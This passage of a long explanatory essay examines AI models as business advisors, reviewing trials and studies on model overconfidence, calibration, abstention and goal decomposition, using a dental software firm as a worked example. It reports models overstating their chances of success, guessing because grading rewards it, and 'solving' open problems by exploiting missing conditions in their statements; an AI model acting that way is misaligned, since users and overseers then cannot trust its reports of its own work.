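| Effect on the share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | up 12 points | down 5 points (could be chance) |
| Effect on the share who mentioned the assistant | up 2 points (could be chance) | up 10 points |

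The last two rows come from the owners' descriptions of recent changes to their businesses. With the AI, weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or advertise. Stronger owners more often described a change specific to their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

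A price cut can lower a firm's profit even when it attracts customers. Suppose each of the dental firm's 600 customers pays $2,000 a year and costs $1,200 to serve, leaving $800. A 20% price cut would halve that to $400, so the firm would need 1,200 customers to make as much as before. If the cut brought in 100 new practices, the firm's yearly earnings from customers would fall from $480,000 to $280,000.

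But the trial doesn't show that discounts and advertising caused the losses. Among owners without the AI, 41% of the weaker half mentioned one or the other, compared with 55% of the stronger half. The weaker half's figure rose to about 53% with the AI, so they discounted and advertised about as often as successful owners did on their own. These tactics therefore can't be bad for everyone. Perhaps the successful owners knew when to use them, which would fit the researchers' account. Or perhaps the weaker owners lost money for some other reason, such as spending what little spare cash they had on changes that needed more.

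Another reason for caution is that the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and their first one sounded plausible too. Also, with fewer than 300 owners using the assistant, a program could easily miss a real difference in how hard their questions were. Both explanations might be partly true.

If the questions were too hard, an AI advisor needs to recognise problems that advice can't fix. If the owners chose badly, the advisor has to give reasonable suggestions and also help owners choose among them. The researchers' general warning at the start evidently did not help the weaker owners choose.

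### Professionals using AI

Experienced professionals might get more out of an AI than the Kenyan owners, most of whom were young and new to business. In earlier experiments on narrow tasks, such as writing press releases and answering customers, AI helped the weaker workers most. But as Otis and colleagues point out, those experiments fixed the task in advance, and the AI's help with it was mostly good or mostly bad. The Kenyan owners had to pick a few ideas from a mix of good and bad ones.

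In a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, although the same model had made consultants faster and better at other tasks. Today's models might well solve that case. Consultants could still make the same mistake on any task that a model can't do but can write about convincingly.

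Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

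The accuracy result means little by itself because the experiment covered one stock over one month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the optimists would have been more accurate. Share prices are also a poor test of advice, since hardly anyone can predict them, as Kahneman and Klein noted. The change in the executives' attitudes is more worrying because it doesn't depend on what the stock did. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends, that its answers sounded authoritative, and that it lacked the caution people feel when they might look foolish in front of colleagues. The experiment can't separate these explanations. But an owner who is already keen on a plan could become even keener after talking to an AI, without having learned anything new about the market.

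*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports another experiment, on how AI changes the way people think about a strategic choice. In it, 348 people with experience of business strategy watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter projects, a water filter bottle and a charger for power sockets. They listed pros and cons and picked the project they expected to do better. The bottle had succeeded and the charger had failed. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes for each project.

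| | Chose the right project, no time limit | Chose the right project, with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 54% |
| With AI | 66% | 65% |

The differences between the four groups are small enough to be due to chance. But the AI changed the participants' analysis a great deal. With no time limit, those who used it considered more than twice as many kinds of factors as those who didn't, such as costs, competitors and funding as well as the appeal to customers. They also felt more overloaded with information and less as though the analysis was their own. Of the four groups, the one that used the AI under time pressure felt the most rushed.

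So a longer list of considerations did not clearly lead to a better choice. But the experiment was a limited test of AI. It used a single pair of projects, and the researchers had told the chatbot to use only what was in the videos, so it couldn't pass on the general knowledge about crowdfunding that may have helped the models in the tournament of 30 projects. The study was also designed to detect fairly large effects, so it could have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

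### Helping the owner choose

A consultant who stays for months can see which suggestions the owner follows and step in when one goes wrong. An AI model that gives one answer can't do this, so its answer has to give the owner more help, especially in choosing among the suggestions.

One way is to say which firms each suggestion suits, since "consider a discount" isn't tailored to any particular firm. The advisor could tell the dental firm that a discount makes sense if practices often turn the software down because of its price and if serving another practice costs very little. It makes much less sense if they turn it down because moving their records is a nuisance. The owner probably knows which is true, or could ask the salespeople. The advisor should also give the main drawback of each suggestion, which the Kenyan assistant's instructions did not ask for. The main drawback of the discount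 is that the firm would need twice as many customers to earn the same profit.

Making fewer suggestions would probably help too. The average Kenyan owner who used the assistant received more than twenty, and somebody with one shop can't try them all. An advisor that favors one idea should say so and explain what would change its recommendation.

There is some evidence that simple advice suits the people whom the Kenyan assistant harmed. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial in which training based on rules of thumb had large benefits for owners with little education and poor business practices, though not for more advanced businesses. In their article for managers, the Kenyan trial's researchers propose decision checklists and explicit warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. These ideas are sensible, but the trial did not test them. A blanket warning against discounts could also deter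 owners who should offer one.

The advisor can also suggest a cheap way to try an idea before the firm commits to it. The consultants in India did something similar because many directors doubted their recommendations at first. They often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones after those had worked.

The dental firm could test a discount by writing to 600 practices that are not yet customers, offering the normal price to 300 randomly chosen practices and 20% off to the other 300. Suppose 15 practices sign up at the normal price. With the figures used above, the discount has to attract 30 to earn the same profit. If it attracts only 18, the firm gives up about $5,000 a year in profit to learn that the discount doesn't pay. Giving the same discount to all 600 existing customers would have cost it $240,000 a year.

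The advisor should work out the figure of 30 and have the owner write it down before the letters go out. Otherwise an owner who likes the idea may look at 18 sign-ups against 15 and decide the discount is working. The advisor should also explain that the test won't show whether customers who came for a low price leave sooner, or whether a rival would respond to a price cut across the whole market. Existing customers may hear about the offer and ask for it too, so the owner needs to decide beforehand what to tell them.

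## How a model can tell that a question is beyond it

A trial like the dental firm's discount letters takes time and money, so an advisor needs some idea of which parts of its advice most need testing. It can state its probability of success before trying, answer the same question several times, check whether its answers to related questions are consistent, and look at its record on similar tasks. Researchers have mostly studied these signals on mathematics, coding and quiz questions, where someone can mark the answers.

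### A hundred open problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes. They told it to estimate its probability of solving each problem and to include only those it put at 50% or higher. It then worked on the problems for about three weeks, using web search, calculation tools and several copies of itself in parallel.

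The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and five that turned out to be badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved 9, or 10.3%, all with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
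| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

As probabilities, these numbers were less accurate than saying 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.351 compared with 0.25 (lower is better). Always stating the true success rate of 10.3% would have scored about 0.093 (0.103 × 0.897), although nobody knew that rate beforehand.

The ranking was better. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.714. It solved about one in four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, compared with one in 14 of the rest. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest.

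Dividing every stated probability by six would have cut the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.090. Stating the same number every time would have given 0.093, so nearly all of the gain comes from getting the general level of the probabilities right.

The evidence for the ranking is also thin, because it rests on nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for related problems, the plausible range for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. They also don't report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it rated highly, that alone could have raised the AUROC.

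Some of the overconfidence may come from letting the model choose which problems to keep. A model that overestimates the difficulty of many problems and underestimates that of many others, then keeps the ones that look easiest, will mostly keep those it has underestimated. Similarly, an advisor that compares twenty plans for the dental firm and recommends the one that looks best is likely to recommend one it has overrated.

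The model also often treated a promising first step as a solution. It estimated an 85% chance of solving one problem, reduced the problem to two simpler conditions, and then could not show that they held. Business advice can fail in the same way. For example, "You will win half the market if you can get insurers to pay dentists sooner" replaces the question of whether you will win half the market with the question of whether you can get insurers to pay sooner, which nobody can answer either.

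### A probability stated before trying

The easiest way to get a model's estimate of its chance of being right is to ask it for a number. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also ask it a yes-or-no question, such as whether its answer is correct, and read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes". The two methods can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several models on hard multiple-choice questions, and they got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities.

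Models are also overconfident when they forecast their success at practical work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models how likely they were to complete tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a server. The average forecast was 13 to 15 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 38 to 41 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

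A model can overestimate its chance of success even after the work is done. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write code for 100 difficult programming tasks and another copy review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but its true success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73% against a true rate of 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%.

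For all three models, estimates made before work began ranked the tasks slightly better than later estimates did, though the differences could be chance. In one case, a model first put its chance of success at 45% because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing plausible-looking code, but the code failed. So before an advisor writes a persuasive plan, the owner should probably ask it how likely it is to be right.

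Models also seem to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models identical answers to exam questions, labelled as either the model's or the user's. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answers were labelled as the model's, depending on how the researchers asked. The owner can use this by pasting the plan into a new chat as somebody else's. It won't always help, since Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex favoured its own code but Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's.

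Asking the reviewer to look for faults is another easy remedy. In the programming study, it lowered all three models' estimates. Claude's and Gemini's estimates seemed to fall further on code that didn't work, as a good reviewer's should, but this could also be chance. GPT's fell by about the same amount whether or not the code worked.

More capable models do not reliably know their limits better. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting their own responses, including whether they would find a question hard, and that larger models were not consistently better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that more capable models were generally no better at predicting their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, although Claude models improved with each generation.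 Every model tested was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by difficulty better than chance.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An advisor can also answer the same question several times, in separate chats, and compare the results. Suppose it estimates ten times what share of the dental firm's customers would leave after a 15% price rise, and the answers range from 2% to 30%. The advisor is evidently guessing, and the owner should not base a budget on any of these estimates.

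Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple consistency check on 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. All four leading models they tested made fewer errors with this check, but each also gave fewer correct answers.

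The method can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. Using several models only partly solves this, because they can share a mistake. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models came from different companies, yet in 87% of tasks they made the same prediction before starting about whether the work would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

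Agreement is especially weak evidence in business, where ten answers may all repeat the same stock advice. If the dental firm gets the advice to focus on a niche all ten times, the reason may only be that this advice is common in business books. Disagreement is more informative for the owner, because at most one of several conflicting estimates can be right.

### Consistency between linked answers

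Some answers must be consistent with each other whatever the facts are. The chance that the dental firm will have at least 1,000 customers in three years can't be higher than the chance that it will have at least 800. The chances that its main rival will raise, cut or keep its prices must add up to 100%. The advisor should answer such questions in separate chats, because within one chat it can see its earlier figures and make the new ones match.

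Models can fail such checks badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models exam questions with four options, only one of them correct, and asked for their confidence in each option separately. When Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave its confidence in percentages, its Brier score across all the options was about 0.70. A score that high is possible only if its four figures added up to more than 170% on average. Dividing each figure by the total makes them add up to 100%, but it doesn't change their order, so it can't move the right option to the top.

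Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of small open models decline questions consistently. A model that declines a question when told to answer only if it is more than 50% sure should also decline when the bar is 90%. The worst of the 12 broke this rule on up to 40% of the questions.

Passing such a check proves little. An advisor that assigns a one-in-three chance to each of a rival's three options is consistent but may know nothing about the rival. The numbers in an invented plan can also add up. If a firm needs 880 practices a year to reach half the market in five years, a plan for eight salespeople to bring in 110 each per year is arithmetically correct, even if nobody in the trade has ever managed more than 30.

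### The record on similar tasks

An advisor can use its record on similar tasks as a base rate for its own success. This takes no introspection, but someone has to grade enough of those tasks. Even after 87 conjectures with 9 successes, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 18.5%.

Showing a model its own record doesn't fully correct its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts, one after another, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and told the model how each attempt had gone. By the end, every model still predicted success more than half the time. The models' choices were generally sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were wrong. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about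 half the contracts and made a profit, although it had become no better at telling which ones it could do.

Correcting the model's estimates from outside works better. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that turned GPT's stated probabilities into realistic ones, which cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 points to 1. But GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected figures were probably close to 35%, its overall success rate, for almost every task. A user could learn from them how often GPT succeeds at this kind of work, but very little about which attempts had succeeded.

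Such corrections may also fail on new material. When Moon fitted one on a set of trivia questions and applied it to another set, with a bar of 75%, it did worse than giving the models an explicit option to abstain. A correction fitted on bookkeeping questions could do at least as badly on pricing questions. Whenever a new model replaces the old one, some of the record also goes out of date.

### When models underrate themselves

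In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several kinds of question. The models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but underconfident on the easiest tests. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people.

In one of their tests, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current minimum age, and estimates the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average estimate was 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. Their estimates rose as the true chance rose, but by too little. The five models that reason at length before answering tracked the true chances much better than the others.

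So an owner can't correct an advisor by dividing all its confidence estimates by the same number. Dividing by six would have worked well for the conjectures, but it would turn a justified 90% confidence in a simple calculation into 15%.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of their categories of question, though it tied for the best Brier score among 15 models. One category contained questions that a model had practically no way to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Most of the better models gave their answers a 25% chance, as they should when guessing among four options, and in fact guessed right somewhat more often. This is reassuring, but the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable. A question about what dentists will pay in three years is harder to recognise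 as a guess, because a model can write a plausible page about it.

A model's doubt can also be as uninformative as its confidence. Three quarters of the way through the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 17% on average, but it succeeded on 27%. Its confidence had fallen slightly more on the tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed.

### Why models learn to guess

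Models may guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. On average, guessing raises its score to 64 and produces 36 wrong answers.

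*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument. It is an earlier version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They also report that on the set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything. It got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer mistakes. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

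Models also make errors because they learn to predict text before developers train them to be helpful. Kalai and colleagues show that this first stage alone produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The dental firm's customer losses don't appear in the training data at all, so the model is making up any figure it gives for them unless the owner supplies the records.

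The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of today's overconfidence they cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the trained chat versions of six models were more accurate but worse calibrated than the original text predictors. That fits the argument, but it would also fit other explanations, such as people preferring confident answers when they rate a model's replies.

### Charging for wrong answers

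The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to tell the model the price. Choose a threshold *t*, the confidence above which an answer is welcome. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering improves the expected score when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and cancelling *pt* from both sides leaves *p* > *t*. So a model gets the best expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 75%, the guessing model in the example above would average 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the honest one would still score 60.

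The rule works only if models can estimate *p* and act on it. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The smaller models that Moon tested barely responded to the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%, although they could answer between 35% and 61% correctly when forced to answer. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they declined. The models were reacting to the wording, so a model that often says "I don't know" has not necessarily estimated its chance of being right.

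Larger models seem to use some internal measure of confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, given no confidence threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. Changing this tendency to abstain is harder. In a study Moon cites, GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

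Models that act on a user's behalf have a similar problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on pairs of tasks, one that they should carry out and one where they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out but only 43.6% of those where it should have held back.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 became less likely to abstain as the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Across the six models tested, the abstention rate was highest, at 41.3%, when the instruction mentioned something that wasn't there, and only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one thing. "Win the market" is much more like the second kind of instruction, since it has many possible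 meanings.

Developers could train for this directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a training method that varies the stated reward for abstaining, and tests it on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Many of the unanswerable questions leave out a premise the answer depends on, as the dental firm owner's question did.

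### Strategy has no proof checker

The conjecture study measured exactly how wrong the model was because a computer checked its proofs within weeks. No such checker exists for a plan to win a market. Nobody can collect 87 marked answers to "Tell us how to win the market", so there is no record for correcting an advisor's confidence in a whole strategy.

Even the proof checker could only check proofs against the question as written. The model "solved" two of the excluded conjectures by exploiting missing conditions in the problem statements. Its proofs were valid, but they didn't answer what the mathematicians had meant to ask. An advisor could likewise give the dental firm a valid answer to the wrong question by defining the market as the practices in one town, where the firm already has the most customers.

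The rough ordering should carry over. The advisor could sort the parts of its answer by how likely each is to be right, and name something outside itself that could correct each one.

| Part of the answer, most reliable first | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| Reaching half the market in five years takes a net 880 practices a year | Arithmetic |
| Most customers who leave do so in their first year | The firm's billing records |
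| A 20% discount would at least double new sign-ups | A trial with randomly chosen practices |
| The main rival would not respond to a price cut | How often rivals have responded in similar markets |

No study described here tested whether models can rank the parts of a strategic answer. When models ranked conjectures and programming tasks, they mostly did slightly to moderately better than chance, and even an AUROC of 0.7 means that about three pairs in ten are in the wrong order. The ranking can help an owner decide what to check first, but it doesn't justify leaving the higher-ranked parts unchecked. If the advisor also gives percentages, the owner should use them only as a ranking until they have been corrected against real results. Forecasts raise further calibration problems, which a later section covers.

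The owner can also use the threshold formula here by replacing the points with money. Suppose that a 20% discount for every customer would add $80,000 a year to profit if it worked and cost $240,000 if it attracted nobody. A mistake costs three times what a success earns, so the advisor should recommend the discount only if it is more than 75% sure. The trial by letter would cost only about $5,000 if the discount failed. If the trial reliably identifies a discount that works, it is worth running when the discount's chance of working is above about 6% (5,000 ÷ 85,000). An advisor whose stated 60% might really mean 10% should not recommend the discount, but it can still recommend the trial.

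## Breaking a vague goal into questions that can be answered

An advisor can't rank the parts of its answer by reliability until the answer has parts. *Decomposition* means splitting a vague goal such as "win the market" into smaller questions that somebody can answer, estimate or test. It takes three steps:

1. Fix what success means, as a number with a deadline.
2. List what must be true for the firm to succeed.
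3. Sort each item on the list as known, estimable, testable or unknowable.

An item is known if a public source or the firm's records contain the answer, and estimable if related figures narrow the answer to a useful range. It is testable if nobody has the answer yet but a cheap trial would produce one. It is unknowable if nobody could find the answer before the firm has to decide.

Suppose the advisor asks the dental firm's owner what winning would mean, and the owner settles on supplying 2,000 practices in three years. That is a fifth of the market and more than three times the 600 the firm supplies now.

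### The firm's arithmetic

The owner can supply two more facts. About 12% of the country's practices change their software supplier each year, and of those that leave a rival, about 10% choose the firm. The advisor can now work out what the target demands:

1. The firm must grow by 1,400 practices.
2. On the way from 600 to 2,000, it will have about 1,300 customers on average. If they leave as often as everybody else's customers, the firm will lose 12% of them a year, or about 468 over three years.
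3. It must therefore win 1,400 + 468 = 1,868 practices.
4. Its rivals will supply the other 8,700 practices on average. If 12% of those leave each year, about 3,132 will leave over three years.
5. The firm must win 1,868 of the 3,132, or 60%.

At its present win rate of 10%, the firm would have about 700 customers in three years. If it doubled the rate to 20%, which would be a fine achievement, it would have about 1,000. Other improvements don't close the gap either:

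| What changes | Share of practices leaving rivals that the firm must win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The firm never loses a customer | 45% |
| Rivals' customers leave twice as often | 30% |
| Both | 22% |

So better selling won't get the firm to 2,000 practices. Either the market would have to change or the firm would have to buy a rival. The market could change if, for example, the government required digital tax records, which would force thousands of practices to replace old software at once, or if a large rival stopped supporting its product. If the firm bought a rival, it would then have to keep the customers. With 2,000 practices it would lose 240 a year, and it would need to win a quarter of the practices leaving other suppliers to stay the same size.

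It took no strategic genius to find this out. The advisor used a handful of numbers and some multiplication, and the result is more useful to the owner than another ten marketing ideas. It also shows which questions to look at next:

| What must be true | Type | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own customers leave at about 12% a year | Known | Check the billing records |
| About 12% of all practices change supplier each year | Estimable | Compare trade surveys with what the salespeople see |
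| More practices would choose the firm if it moved their records for them | Testable | Offer this to a random half of the practices that enquire |
| No large software company will buy the main rival | Unknowable | Choose a plan that works either way |

### Issue trees

Management consultants do much of this with an *issue tree*, a diagram that puts the main question at the top and splits it into smaller questions, which split again. They try to make the branches at each level "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning that no two overlap and together they cover everything. Barbara Minto popularised this rule at McKinsey.

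Branches follow this rule automatically when they add or multiply to give the quantity above them. The firm's growth is the practices it wins minus the practices it loses. Its win rate is the share of departing practices that consider the firm, multiplied by the share of those that choose it. Suppose 25% consider the firm and 40% of those choose it, which gives the present 10%. The firm is then doing well with the practices that consider it, but three quarters never do. Even if all of them did and 40% still chose the firm, the win rate would be 40%, well short of 60%.

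A tree with branches such as "product", "price" and "people" doesn't guarantee that each issue fits under exactly one branch. A slow help desk could belong under two of them, and a change in tax law doesn't belong under any.

### Rumelt's diagnosis and Martin's conditions

An issue tree organises a problem but doesn't determine what to do. Richard Rumelt, a strategy scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011) that a strategy needs a *diagnosis* of what makes the situation difficult, a *guiding policy* that sets an overall approach to that difficulty, and *coherent actions* that carry out the policy and support one another. Rumelt complains that many company strategies are only goals, and by his standard so is "2,000 practices in three years".

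For the dental firm, the diagnosis might be that practices put up with software they dislike because moving their records is a nuisance, so they mostly switch when something forces them to, such as the sale of the practice. The guiding policy would then be to focus on practices with new owners. The actions might be to move their records for free, pay dental practice brokers for introductions, and stop general advertising to fund both.

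Rumelt's account of a 1998 conversation with Steve Jobs bears on targets like the firm's. Jobs had rescued Apple by cutting most of its products, and Rumelt asked him how the company could ever get beyond a small niche in personal computers. Jobs said he was going to wait for the next big thing. That's a reasonable answer when arithmetic shows that a company can't grow much under present conditions, but we remember it because the next big thing came along, and for plenty of other firms that waited, it presumably never did.

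Roger Martin, a former dean of the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, starts from the options instead. Managers who argue about which option is right tend to defend their favourites, so Martin has them ask of each option, "What would have to be true for this to be a good choice?" They then test the condition they doubt most. If it doesn't hold, they can drop the option without testing the other conditions.

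*Bringing Science to the Art of Strategy* (Lafley, Martin and colleagues, 2012) describes how Procter & Gamble used this method on Olay, a cheap skin cream that it hoped to sell as a more prestigious product. One condition was that women who bought expensive creams in department stores would accept a higher-priced Olay. P&G had to test prices to find out, because nobody could have deduced the result from a tree. At $12.99, the cream appealed mostly to shoppers from ordinary stores. Interest fell at $15.99 but rose sharply at $18.99, where department-store shoppers began to take the product seriously. Lafley ran the company and Martin advised it, so they had reason to choose a flattering example.

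For the dental firm to succeed with new owners, enough practices must be sold, the new owners must choose the software themselves, and the firm must reach them before its rivals do. Suppose sales of practices account for a third of all changes of supplier. If the firm won half of those and still won 10% of the rest, its overall win rate would be 23% and it would have about 1,100 customers in three years. The advisor should tell the owner that this would nearly double the firm's customers but still leave it short of 2,000.

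### Do people estimate better from parts?

The case for these methods rests largely on consultants' experience, but researchers have run experiments on simpler questions. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. Some, chosen at random, estimated each quantity directly. The rest estimated parts that the researchers had selected, which combined to give the answer.

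Seven of the ten results appear below. An error of 2 means that the typical answer was twice or half the true figure.

| Quantity | True figure | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
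| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating the parts separately improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although two of those gains could be due to chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of about 20-fold on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a typical improvement of three- to fourfold, which is still large.

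The question about Argentine immigrants shows why the method can fail. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so splitting the question gave them several hard guesses to make instead of one. Errors in the parts can also compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

People who estimated in parts were only slightly less overconfident than those who guessed directly. On average, they expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 9% did. Those who guessed directly expected 39% to fall within that range, and 11% did.

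No number in the dental firm's calculation is above 10,000, so the calculation falls in the range where guessing the parts didn't help. It is still useful because the owner can look up or check the parts. If an AI model invented the number of practices, the rate of leaving and the win rate, the owner would have no reason to trust the resulting 60% more than a direct guess.

### Tests with language models

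Small models estimate poorly when they have to guess the parts of a calculation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave five open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. When the models listed factors for a program to multiply, the share of answers that were more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The program did the arithmetic correctly, so the errors came from the factors. Giving the models a list of reference values made the results even worse.

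In a larger test with 15 models, pooling the answers of thirty copies of the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because the copies made much the same mistake. Today's leading models would probably do better, since none of the tested models could reason at length before answering and the largest was far smaller than today's leading models.

Breaking a question into parts works better when the model can research each part. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) tested this on 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by December. An AI agent split each question into three to five smaller ones. GPT-5 researched and forecast those, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. The extra step improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

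All of that gain came from better calibration, while the forecasts' ranking ability fell slightly. The version with smaller questions also had more research, some of it gathered two days later, so the extra information may have helped as much as the breakdown did. A fair comparison would have spent the same effort researching the main question.

How a forecaster combines the parts also matters. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested programs that predict whether training data will make an AI model misbehave, and found that a system built from four separate signals outperformed 17 leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well when it had the same four signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The better system had learned from past cases how to combine the signals. Its performance levelled off at about 1,000 cases, and no strategy advisor has that many to learn from.

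### Which smaller questions are worth asking?

According to *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a useful smaller question should be specific, can be settled, and has an answer that would change what we believe about the main question. If the main question is whether the US will have a recession within two years, "Will the economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague to settle. "Will investment in AI data centres plateau or shrink in the next six months?" is much better.

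The usefulness of a question has a standard measure, its *value of information*. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

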